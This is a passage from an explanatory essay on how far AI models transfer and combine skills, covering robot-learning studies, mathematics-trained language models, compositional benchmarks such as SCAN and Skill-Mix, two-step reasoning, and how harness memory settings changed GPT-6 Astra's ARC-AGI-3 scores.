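| New task | Trained on everything | Trained only on text and images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swing a pole upright | best result | no benefit |
| Assemble parts with a simulated robot arm | best result | worse than no training |
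| Collect apples in a 3D maze | helped, but no more than training on other mazes | helped |
| Atari boxing | worse than no training | worse than no training |

Captioning pictures probably helped with the maze because the maze looks a bit like a photograph, whereas Boxing does not resemble anything else in the training data. On a real robot, Gato learned to stack a blue block on a green one with a 60% success rate, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch. But Gato had already been trained to stack red blocks on blue ones, and it also received simulated demonstrations of the new task.

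In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023), from 21 institutions, tried to get robots to learn from one another. They pooled more than a million recorded movements from 22 kinds of robot and trained two existing models on data from nine robot arms. The resulting RT-X models could outperform versions trained only on data from the test site. This was a respectable degree of transfer, because the same numerical command could produce quite different movements on different robots. *RoboCat* (2023) likewise found that adding new tasks to a robot's training improved its performance on the original ones. It was less clear exactly what the robots had learned from one another, as *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) later noted.

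Specialized programs can still outperform a general one. In *UniDex-ViTac (2026)*, a single program controlling a robot hand succeeded 68.3% of the time across ten objects, 26 percentage points less than ten programs that each handled one object. The comparison favored the specialized programs because they were given precise information that the general program had to infer from sensor data.

The number of practice tasks also affects transfer. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) had a robot model practise several tasks at once and tested it on others. When the practice tasks were varied enough, the model improved on tasks it had never tried. It improved most when a second network that had learned to estimate how promising each action was guided the training. Training the model to copy its own successful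 attempts worked much less well.

### Training a language model only on mathematics

Researchers can run similar experiments on language models, and mathematics is a convenient subject because a computer can check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that had learned to predict text but had little further training. They trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems in two ways.

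In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce correct solutions that a larger model wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. The untrained copy is the control.

| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
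| Graduate science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Healthcare exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions about a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting invented facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model improved on every other test, though only slightly at following instructions. The most impressive gain was in programming, where its score rose by 11 points without any programming practice. After supervised fine-tuning, the model improved nearly as much in mathematics but did worse on six of the eight other tests.

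The enormous gain in planning is probably not what it seems. That test consists of yes/no and multiple-choice questions, so a score of 10.7% is worse than guessing. The untrained model must often have failed to give an answer in the required form, and both kinds of training fixed that. Without the planning test, the average gain on the other three reasoning tests was 9.5 points for reinforcement learning and 0.9 for supervised fine-tuning. (Huan and colleagues print an average of 60.0 for reinforcement learning on all four, but their own scores average 51.0.)

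Some of the losses may be misleading for the same reason. A model that scores 2.3% on a yes-or-no test of spotting invented facts has more likely stopped answering properly than started choosing the wrong answer almost every time.

Huan and colleagues also tested more than twenty existing models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning consistently transferred more. They measured transfer with an index that divides the average percentage gain in other subjects by the gain in mathematics. This index can give odd results. One fine-tuned model scored 741.5 for other reasoning tasks, against 79.6 for the model trained with reinforcement learning, mainly because the fine-tuned model had improved so little at mathematics.

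### The same problems with a different model

A year later, in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen and added Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model. Training on the same 48,000 mathematics problems improved both models at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems helped Qwen with programming, but not with everything else.

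So the effect of mathematics training on other subjects varies. The two models may have differed partly because Google had already trained Gemma to answer questions, whereas Qwen could still gain a lot just by learning how to respond. Supervised fine-tuning lowered Gemma's scores on every kind of test outside mathematics and Qwen's on most of them. Cheng and colleagues think Qwen's scores fell less because another Qwen model had written the training solutions.

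They explain transfer by separating the choice of a strategy from carrying it out. Reinforcement learning makes a model favour the strategies that worked in training, and it then favours them on other problems that look similar to it. For a single training problem, their formula says that

new probability ∝ old probability × (p_after / p_before)^c

The first two probabilities are for using a strategy on an untrained problem. The other two, p_before and p_after, are for using it on the training problem, and c is how much the model's representations of the two problems overlap.

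Suppose a model is equally likely to use algebra or trial and error on a new problem, and c is 0.5. Training on another problem raises its use of algebra on that problem from 20% to 80%. The factor for algebra is √4 = 2 and the factor for trial and error is √0.25 = 0.5, so the model now uses algebra on the new problem 80% of the time. Assuming it makes no other mistakes, its success rate on the new problem rises from 50% to 80% if only algebra works, and falls to 20% if only trial and error works. The same training can therefore help with one subject and harm another.

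The strategies Qwen used fit this account fairly well. Across 240 questions, the average number of different strategies in its answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. On one programming question, the untrained model used three strategies, while the trained model used binary search in all sixteen attempts.

Training mainly made the model's good answers more frequent. Given 1,024 attempts at each mathematics problem, the untrained model often solved more problems than the trained one. But training may also have taught the model something new. On a puzzle called BoxNet, training on mathematics raised the share of problems that Qwen solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. About one in eight of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the untrained model's sixteen attempts at the same question, though more attempts might have produced it.

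A better choice of strategy is still useful transfer. It resembles what happened to the volunteer who learned to correct for guessing too low.

### Other subjects, other directions

Transfer between two subjects is often stronger in one direction than the other. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards (2026)*, mathematics was the most useful subject to train on, while training on database queries slightly harmed mathematics. These comparisons use the accuracy that the method can guarantee rather than measured scores, so they may understate the gains.

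*When Domains Interact (2026)* trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, and tested it on all four. Training on other subjects hurt performance in mathematics and science more than in logic and puzzles. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training (2025)*, training on mathematics improved performance on mathematics tests of very different difficulty, but it barely helped with programming or science and made larger models worse at logic puzzles.

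Surface similarity between tasks is a poor guide to whether skill at one will transfer to another. *Paying Less Generalization Tax (2026)* trained AI agents in one simulated setting and tested them in others. In one comparison, an agent trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, did better at household chores than one trained on online shopping.

In these experiments, practice at mathematics made a model worse at logic, which would not happen if there were only one underlying ability, but better at programming, which would not happen if all abilities were unrelated. The results therefore fit neither Epoch AI's deep world nor its contingent one.

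### Languages and shared representations

Some of the clearest transfer in language models is between languages. In 2019 Telmo Pires and colleagues at Google took a model trained on text in 104 languages and trained it further to label parts of speech in Urdu. It then labelled 91% of Hindi words correctly, without training on any labelled Hindi. Spoken Hindi and Urdu are very similar, but they use different scripts, so the model could not have relied on matching spellings. Transfer between less similar languages, such as English and Japanese, was weaker.

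A likely explanation is that the model uses some of the same internal patterns for both languages, as the toy network used w₁ for both tasks. If a network represents "small" and "petit" in the same way, anything it learns about one will affect the other.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Mostly the same features, meaning patterns of activity that correspond to a recognisable idea, became active for smallness and oppositeness in all three languages, while separate features tracked the language. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "opposite" with one for "synonym", the model gave a synonym in each language. This is good evidence that the shared pattern affects the answer, but the experiment covered only a few simple prompts and does not show that mathematics and programming share features in the same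 way.

Huan and colleagues also examined the activity inside their models, but less precisely, by measuring how far training had shifted its average pattern. On mathematics questions the shift was 8.5 after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after supervised fine-tuning, which fits their view that reinforcement learning preserves more of what a model already has. But on tests that need little reasoning, the shifts were almost equal (36.9 and 38.2), even though one model had improved on those tests and the other had got much worse. The size of the shift therefore doesn't explain the forgetting.

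### How new was the test?

All these experiments on language models have the same problem, which is that outsiders rarely know what data a model was trained on. The training data includes so much of the web that it may contain the exact test questions.

Mingqi Wu and colleagues checked this in 2025 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an earlier model from the same family as those above. They gave it the first 60% of each question from MATH-500, one of the four mathematics tests that Huan and colleagues used. The model completed more than half of the questions word for word, but it could not complete any from a test published after its release.

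Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning raised the same model's score on MATH-500 by about 21 points even when they rewarded its answers at random, compared with 29 points when they rewarded correct ones. The model cannot learn mathematics from random rewards, so the training must have brought out something it could already do.

Comparing a model with a copy that did not get the mathematics training removes part of the problem, because both were first trained on the same text. If the mathematics problems contained no programming text, such text cannot explain the 11-point gain in programming. But Qwen had been trained on a great deal of code before the experiment. Practice at mathematics may have helped it use what it learned from that code, which is different from making programming easier for a model never trained on code.

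Testing the second possibility would require training a model from scratch on data with all programming removed. DeepMind could leave Atari boxing out of Gato's training data because it had assembled that data itself. Removing every trace of programming from a large part of the web would be much harder.

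## Experiments on combining known skills

A model can learn every skill a task requires and still fail because it doesn't combine them. To detect this, researchers check that the model has each skill, then give it a combination it has never practised. Suppose f deletes repeated neighbouring letters, so that "tihess" becomes "tihes", and g reverses a word. A model that can do both should work out that g(f("tihess")) is "sehit". As in the earlier example of the fruit and the invoice, 90% reliability on each function should give about 81% on pairs, 73% on chains of three and 66% on chains of four.

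### Systematicity and SCAN

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made this question important in 1988. They pointed out that human thought is systematic: anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They proposed that this is because the mind builds thoughts by combining reusable parts according to rules, much as we combine words into sentences. They argued that a neural network could learn one of the two sentences without the other, so even if a network were systematic, its design would not explain why. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) calls the evidence from the next thirty years inconclusive.

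*Generalization without systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced a sharper test called SCAN, in which a network has to translate about 20,000 commands, such as "jump twice" or "walk left and run", into sequences of actions. When the commands were split at random between training and testing, the networks got more than 99% right. When the test commands called for longer sequences of actions than the training commands, the best network got about 21% right. In another version, the training commands included "run twice", "walk twice" and many similar combinations, but "jump" appeared only by itself. The best network got about 1% of the new "jump" commands right. By contrast, a person who learns an invented adjective, "daxy", can immediately use it in new sentences.

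*Jump to better conclusions* objected that a network could do well on SCAN without generalising strongly. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Lake and Baroni also came to criticise their own tests. In their follow-up with João Loula, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), networks that already knew how to use "jump", "around" and "right" had to understand the new phrase "jump around right". The networks generalised considerably more than before, but still not systematically.

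This failure has since disappeared. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google got a version of GPT-3 to solve at least 99% of every version of SCAN. They gave it 14 examples and had it break each command into smaller ones and solve those first. A year later Lake and Baroni trained a small network on a long series of puzzles, each with its own invented words, so that it had to keep working out new meanings and combining them. It got fewer than 1% of new combinations of SCAN words wrong, although it still failed on longer sequences. Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly reply that this network's training, not its design, made it systematic. But training is easier to change than design, which helps anyone who wants to build a systematic network.

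### Long multiplication

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, argued that chatbots had a similar problem with multi-step calculations. To multiply 49 by 7, for example, one multiplies 9 by 7 to get 63, writes down the 3 and carries the 6, then multiplies 4 by 7 to get 28 and adds the 6 to get 34, so the answer is 343. GPT-4 got 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew. Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect at the sizes it had been trained on but failed at larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step.

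Their explanation is that such models match pieces of a problem to pieces of calculations they have seen, instead of following a procedure. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get that digit right without doing the rest of the multiplication. Dziri and colleagues found that models learn such shortcuts.

The falling accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps. If a three-digit multiplication takes 20 steps, a model that is right 97.4% of the time at each step will get 59% of the answers right. With 60 steps, it would get only 21% right. It is harder to explain this way why the trained GPT-3 failed on larger numbers, since its scores on smaller ones were almost perfect.

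But in 2024 Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, a much smaller network, to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing out any steps. They first had it write out every step, then gradually removed the steps from its training examples. Leading models no longer have serious trouble with three-digit multiplication either, since they can reason at length or run a calculator. More generally, however, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, accept that language models now do some superhuman tasks but still consider them unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones.

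### Several skills in a few sentences

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, tested whether models can combine skills in ordinary writing. They listed 101 language skills, such as using a metaphor or a red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from the question), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. A program picks a topic and k skills at random, and the model has to illustrate all the skills in at most k − 1 sentences. For the topic of duelling, GPT-4 had to include a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics. It wrote as a duellist whose victory was as certain as a falling object and who could lose only because of uneven ground. The researchers themselves took more than seven minutes on average to answer a four-skill question.

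The table shows the share of tasks on which a model got full marks in at least one of three attempts. The stricter test leaves out the 17 most common skills and gives no credit for a skill the model mentions by name.

| Skills requested | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, stricter test | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
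| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |

GPT-4 scored 94% when combining two skills. If each extra pair were as easy as the first, it would score about 83% with six skills (0.94 cubed). It scored 29%, so fitting more skills into a short text made it worse at each of them.

Yu and colleagues also used the random choice of skills to estimate how many successes GPT-4 could have copied from its training data. In a large collection of web text, the average skill on the stricter list appeared in at most 1.44% of the pieces of text and the average topic in at most 0.22%. The collection contained at most 50 billion pieces. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of pieces that show a particular set of k skills on a particular topic is at most

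0.0144^k × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000

For four skills this ratio is about 4.7, so every combination could have appeared in GPT-4's training data. For five skills it is 0.07, so at most 7% of the combinations had appeared there. GPT-4 succeeded on 12%, so at least two fifths of its successes were on new combinations. For six skills, at most 0.1% of the combinations had appeared and GPT-4 succeeded on 8%, so nearly all of its successes were on new combinations.

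This argument is good but not conclusive. GPT-4's training data was secret, and if it was ten times larger than this collection, the argument fails for five skills but still holds for six. Skills also may not occur independently, and Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs. Political speeches, for instance, probably contain metaphors and red herrings together.

The test also requires only a loose kind of combination. A model can write a metaphor without first writing a red herring, whereas the cook in the earlier example had to know about the allergy before choosing a flour. Yu and colleagues also didn't test the skills one at a time, but assumed that the models knew each skill because Wikipedia covers it. Qwen-14B-Chat beat LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on exam questions, programming and school arithmetic, but got full marks on only 16% of the two-skill tasks, compared with 28% for LLaMA.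 The integration view predicts differences like this, but without separate tests of each skill, Qwen may simply have been worse at some of them.

### Teaching a model to compose functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, checked the individual skills as well as their combination. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, gave them meaningless names such as func_16, and taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, what each one does. Then they hid the definitions, trained copies of the model in different ways, and tested the copies on new combinations of the functions.

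| Second stage of training | Pairs | Chains of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (expected score if each function is 90% reliable) | 81% | 73% |
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Copying its own correct solutions to pairs | 15% | under 3% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The copy that practised single functions got about 90% of them right but could barely combine them. On chains of three, it ignored the combination in more than half of its answers, for example by applying only one function, and misread how the functions fitted together in more than a third. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model never ignored the combination. It also solved 15% of chains of four, which it had never practised. Most of its remaining failures came from a mistake in applying a single function.

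Those mistakes are more frequent than expected. If the model trained on pairs was also 90% reliable on single functions, mistakes with them should have caused about 27% of the chains of three to fail, but they caused 40% or more to fail. A likely reason is that one function produces unusual inputs for the next. For example, one function wraps every letter in double angle brackets, which turns ten letters into fifty characters, but the model had learned the functions on strings of three to ten letters. A model can be reliable at a skill on ordinary inputs and still fail when the input comes from another skill.

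Yuan and colleagues also tested whether learning to combine string functions helped a model with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, as in 95 + 18 − 14 = 99. They first taught the model the basics of Countdown. Practice on pairs of string functions then raised its accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, while practice on single functions raised it only to about 20%. A copy that had learned to combine string functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely. Practice with one kind of combination thus improved the model's performance on another, which is some evidence against the earlier suggestion that every kind might be a separate skill.

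Models trained only on separate skills are usually bad at combining them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills but in almost all cases could not solve problems that required both. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that models learning from examples in the prompt need to recognise that a task combines skills and match each skill to the right step.

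Researchers disagree about how much help a model needs before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five arithmetic problems. The model improved a great deal if it had already studied worked examples of two-problem chains, but not at all if it had studied only single problems. The paper says this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model needed no worked examples of pairs. The results may differ because the first combinations were not equally hard. Reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward. A model that starts with pairs will probably get a few right by luck, but one that starts with chains of three to five may never get any right.

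Models also get better at combining skills when they practise on more ordinary problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined mathematics problems in pairs, so that solving the second required the answer to the first. A model with 4 billion parameters that practised on these pairs solved 69% of chains of three problems, compared with 40% for one that practised on the original problems. For models with 14 billion parameters, the figures were 80% and 70%.

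How hard a combination is to learn depends on its structure as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied models trained on Countdown. The models learned to find solutions with structures they had not seen in training, but they mastered balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before lopsided ones. They continued to struggle with expressions nested on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)).

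### Two-step questions

Models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether they can combine facts without doing this, researchers ask two-step questions and require an immediate answer.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught GPT-4o and three smaller models facts about invented people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They also gave the models practice questions, with answers, about where a person's spouse was born, using 450 other couples. When asked where Russ's spouse was born, the models usually answered correctly if they could first write that the spouse was Hay. If they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though they knew both facts perfectly.

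The same models could combine two facts when both had been in the same training document or were in the prompt. They also often succeeded when only one of the facts was invented. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. Balesni and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from the results on invented couples that language models can't combine facts without writing out their reasoning.

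In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) controlled all the text used to train their networks. They invented 100,000 people with friends and enemies and trained small networks on their biographies. The networks correctly answered 97% of questions about single facts but only about 1% of two-step questions such as "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" The researchers then added two-step statements about some of the people to the training text. This raised accuracy on new two-step questions about those people to up to 76%, but accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1% to 2%. The networks seem to have learned to combine facts about particular people rather than facts in general.

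*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a more surprising failure, since the question itself contained all the facts. It listed three people's birth years and which other people shared each one. Even networks with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat a one-in-three guess. The models that Balesni and colleagues tested could combine facts from a prompt, but they had much more training, including practice at two-step questions.

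Commercial models do much better on real facts, though nobody can be sure how often they are recalling an answer they have read. In tests by Balesni and colleagues, the gap between answers with and without written reasoning may have been narrower for larger models. *Omanic* (2026) found that even when models had answered every step of a question correctly on its own, their immediate answers to the full question were right only about 60% of the time.

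### Where the intermediate result gets lost

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced an intermediate step in Claude 3.5 Haiku's processing when they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active inside the model and helped activate features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

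To find out why this sometimes fails, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer network on invented facts. They taught it every single fact, but two-step combinations of only some of them. In terms of the earlier example, the network has to get from Russ to Hay and from Hay to Showing:

1. The lower layers work out that Russ's spouse is Hay. By the fifth layer, the network has a clear internal representation of her.
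2. The upper layers take that representation and have to find Hay's birthplace.
3. They succeed if Hay's birthplace was the second step of some other question in training. They fail if the network has met it only as a single fact.

The third step fails because training on direct questions about single facts never teaches the network's upper layers to look up a birthplace. When someone asks directly where Hay was born, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into a word.

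This account also explains why written reasoning helps so much. Once the model has written "Hay", the name goes back in at the bottom layer, and the lower layers can look up her birthplace as usual. Zhang, Wang and colleagues got a similar benefit without writing by passing the intermediate result through the same layers a second time. The redesigned network could answer every kind of two-step question in their test.

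In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) found a related fault in three ordinary language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. After further training on a changed fact, for example that a person is now a citizen of Japan, the models could repeat the fact at least 97% of the time. But they correctly answered only about 30% of two-step questions that depended on it, such as who that person's head of state is. A quarter to a half of their wrong answers gave the intermediate result, which in this example would be "Japan".

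The training had taught the models to say "Japan", but the middle layers, where the second step gets its information, still mostly represented the old country. When Shi replaced that representation with the model's usual one for the new country, one model's accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the test rose from under 30% to about 55%. Shi then designed a training method that corrects the representation from the start. After this training, the same model correctly answered 71% of the full set of two-step questions about new facts, compared with 54% of those about facts it already knew. So a model can know a fact well enough to repeat it without storing it in a form that the next step can use, and testing only whether it can repeat the fact won't detect the problem.

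### Robots and long documents

Vision-language-action models control robots by turning a camera picture and a written instruction into movements. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) cites evidence that these models can struggle with new combinations of skills they have learned. For example, a robot that can open a drawer and put a cup on a plate might still fail to put the cup in the drawer. Recording a demonstration of every combination would take far too long, so the paper proposes making better use of existing demonstrations of the separate skills.

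A harness can do some of the combining for language models. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab trained a model to act as a coordinator. It writes a program that cuts a long document into pieces, sends them to fresh copies of a model and combines their answers, so the coordinator doesn't read the full document. Each copy gets a short, familiar job even if the whole task is new. After training only on short tasks, the system could handle tasks 2 to 64 times longer. Training on classifying questions also helped it with questions about spam messages. The same model without the harness often learned the short tasks faster, but transferred much less of what it learned to the long ones.

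The researchers applied the training only to the coordinator's decisions, so the system improved mainly by learning to divide up and combine work. But many of its tasks split into independent pieces, which are easier to combine than the steps of the almond cake.

### Is combining a separate skill?

He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models get better at combining skills only by getting better at each skill, in which case practising the skills separately should be enough. Their paper, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used tasks on lists and other data structures. For example, a single-step task could be to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A chain could then delete the first number and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. One copy of a small Qwen model practised single-step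 tasks and another practised chains, for the same number of training steps.

| Type of task | Practice on single steps | Practice on chains or whole tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeating one operation | slight improvement on chains | improved on single steps and chains |
| Switching between insertion and deletion | little or no improvement on chains | improved on single steps and chains |
| Merging results from separate branches | almost perfect on single steps, but near zero on longer whole tasks | much better on whole tasks, but worse as they got longer |

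Accumulated errors are unlikely to explain the bottom row. A model that gets each of 30 steps right 99% of the time would still finish 74% of the tasks. He and colleagues also found early signs of the same pattern in tests where models had to use software tools.

Combining abilities therefore seems to be partly a separate skill, which a model can learn through practice when it already knows the parts. It does not seem to be one skill that works equally well everywhere. Practice with string functions helped with Countdown only when the model knew the basics of Countdown, and the networks that Karmim and colleagues trained could not extend what they had learned to new people. The parts matter too, but a model that scores high on each part must also handle the inputs that other parts produce and store its knowledge where later steps can use it.

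Most of the experiments that carefully measured the individual skills used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, because researchers can control what such models learn. Leading commercial models may have practised so many combinations of skills that few useful ones are new to them. That would make them better at tasks that combine skills, but much harder to test for whether they had learned to combine skills in general or only a very large number of specific combinations.

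## Tests in unfamiliar games, and the effect of memory

Outsiders can't know which combinations of skills a leading model has already practised, so a fair test needs tasks that are new to it. The best-known attempt at such a test is the ARC-AGI series, which François Chollet began in 2019 alongside his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. The latest version puts a model into small computer games without telling it the rules or the goal. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the tests, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses that differed in how much of its earlier thinking the model could still use. Its best score was 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

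### From grid puzzles to games

Each puzzle in the original ARC-AGI shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as "fill every closed shape with red", turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same format but requires several steps of reasoning. People take about 30 seconds on an average puzzle from the original set and about 300 seconds on one from ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the latest version.

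AI systems did poorly on these puzzles for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the original set by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Opus 4.5, the best commercial model that ARC Prize (2025) had verified by the end of 2025, scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the original set and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

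Training on similar puzzles may explain some of this progress. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC puzzles use those codes, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. The foundation concluded that its puzzles were well represented in the model's training data.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is harder to practise for. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys and an undo button, and in some games can click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The designers assume only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and can bump into one another. The first level is easy and shows how the controls work, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

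A player therefore has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and make a plan, with each step depending on the others. ARC Prize wrote 135 games and published 25 of them. It uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition.

### Scoring against the median human

ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public and had about ten of them try each game. For each level, the human baseline h is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. A model that finishes in a actions scores

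(h / a)²

for that level, up to a maximum of 115%. If the median person needs 20 actions and the model needs 40, the model scores 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels the weights run from 1 to 6, so a model that matches the median on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29%.

A score of 100% is much better than an average person would get. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each game. Its table lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who played another did. People who gave up on a level don't count towards its median. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

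### Why the models of early 2026 failed

When ARC Prize released the games, the best of the leading models it tested, Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The most common problem was that the models failed to combine the separate things they had learned about a game. In one game, the player has to copy a picture by turning a container and dipping it in paint. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the container by its fourth move and had seen another key apply the paint by its sixth, but it never worked out that it should turn the container to the right angle and then dip it.

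The models also had trouble carrying lessons from one level to the next. In another game, Opus 4.7 wrongly believed that clicking teleported its character, but the first level happened to be forgiving enough that it still won in 37 actions. The next level required pushing shapes into place, but Opus kept clicking on the targets. Both models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Breakout or Tetris.

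These look like faults in the models, but some of the trouble came from the harness.

### What the standard harness discarded

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. This puzzled its developers, because the same model had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what they found when they looked at the benchmark games it had played.

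GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before it replies. After every move, ARC Prize's harness deleted that reasoning and kept only the move and its accompanying short note. The model still had a record of pressing a key 20 moves earlier, but not of what the press was meant to test, so it had to work the game out again on every turn.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold only about 42 pictures, while some single levels take a person 50 actions.

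OpenAI ran the model again with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of deleting the earliest part. With both settings on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI did not report how much each setting contributed.

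OpenAI stood to gain from this result, but Chollet largely accepted the argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use. ARC Prize then began publishing results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's features for preserving reasoning and summarising.

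### The same model in two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to get the full comparison. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores on the semi-private games at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much it thinks before each reply.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
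| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising effort from low to maximum more than tripled Astra's score in the Standard harness but made almost no difference in the Provider Adapter. The differences between the Provider Adapter scores are too small to interpret because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. Astra did far better with no extra reasoning and a good memory than with maximum reasoning and a poor memory. This makes sense if Astra spent most of its effort in the Standard harness working out the same rules again and again. When Astra solved a game in both harnesses at the same setting, it used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times faster in the Provider Adapter.

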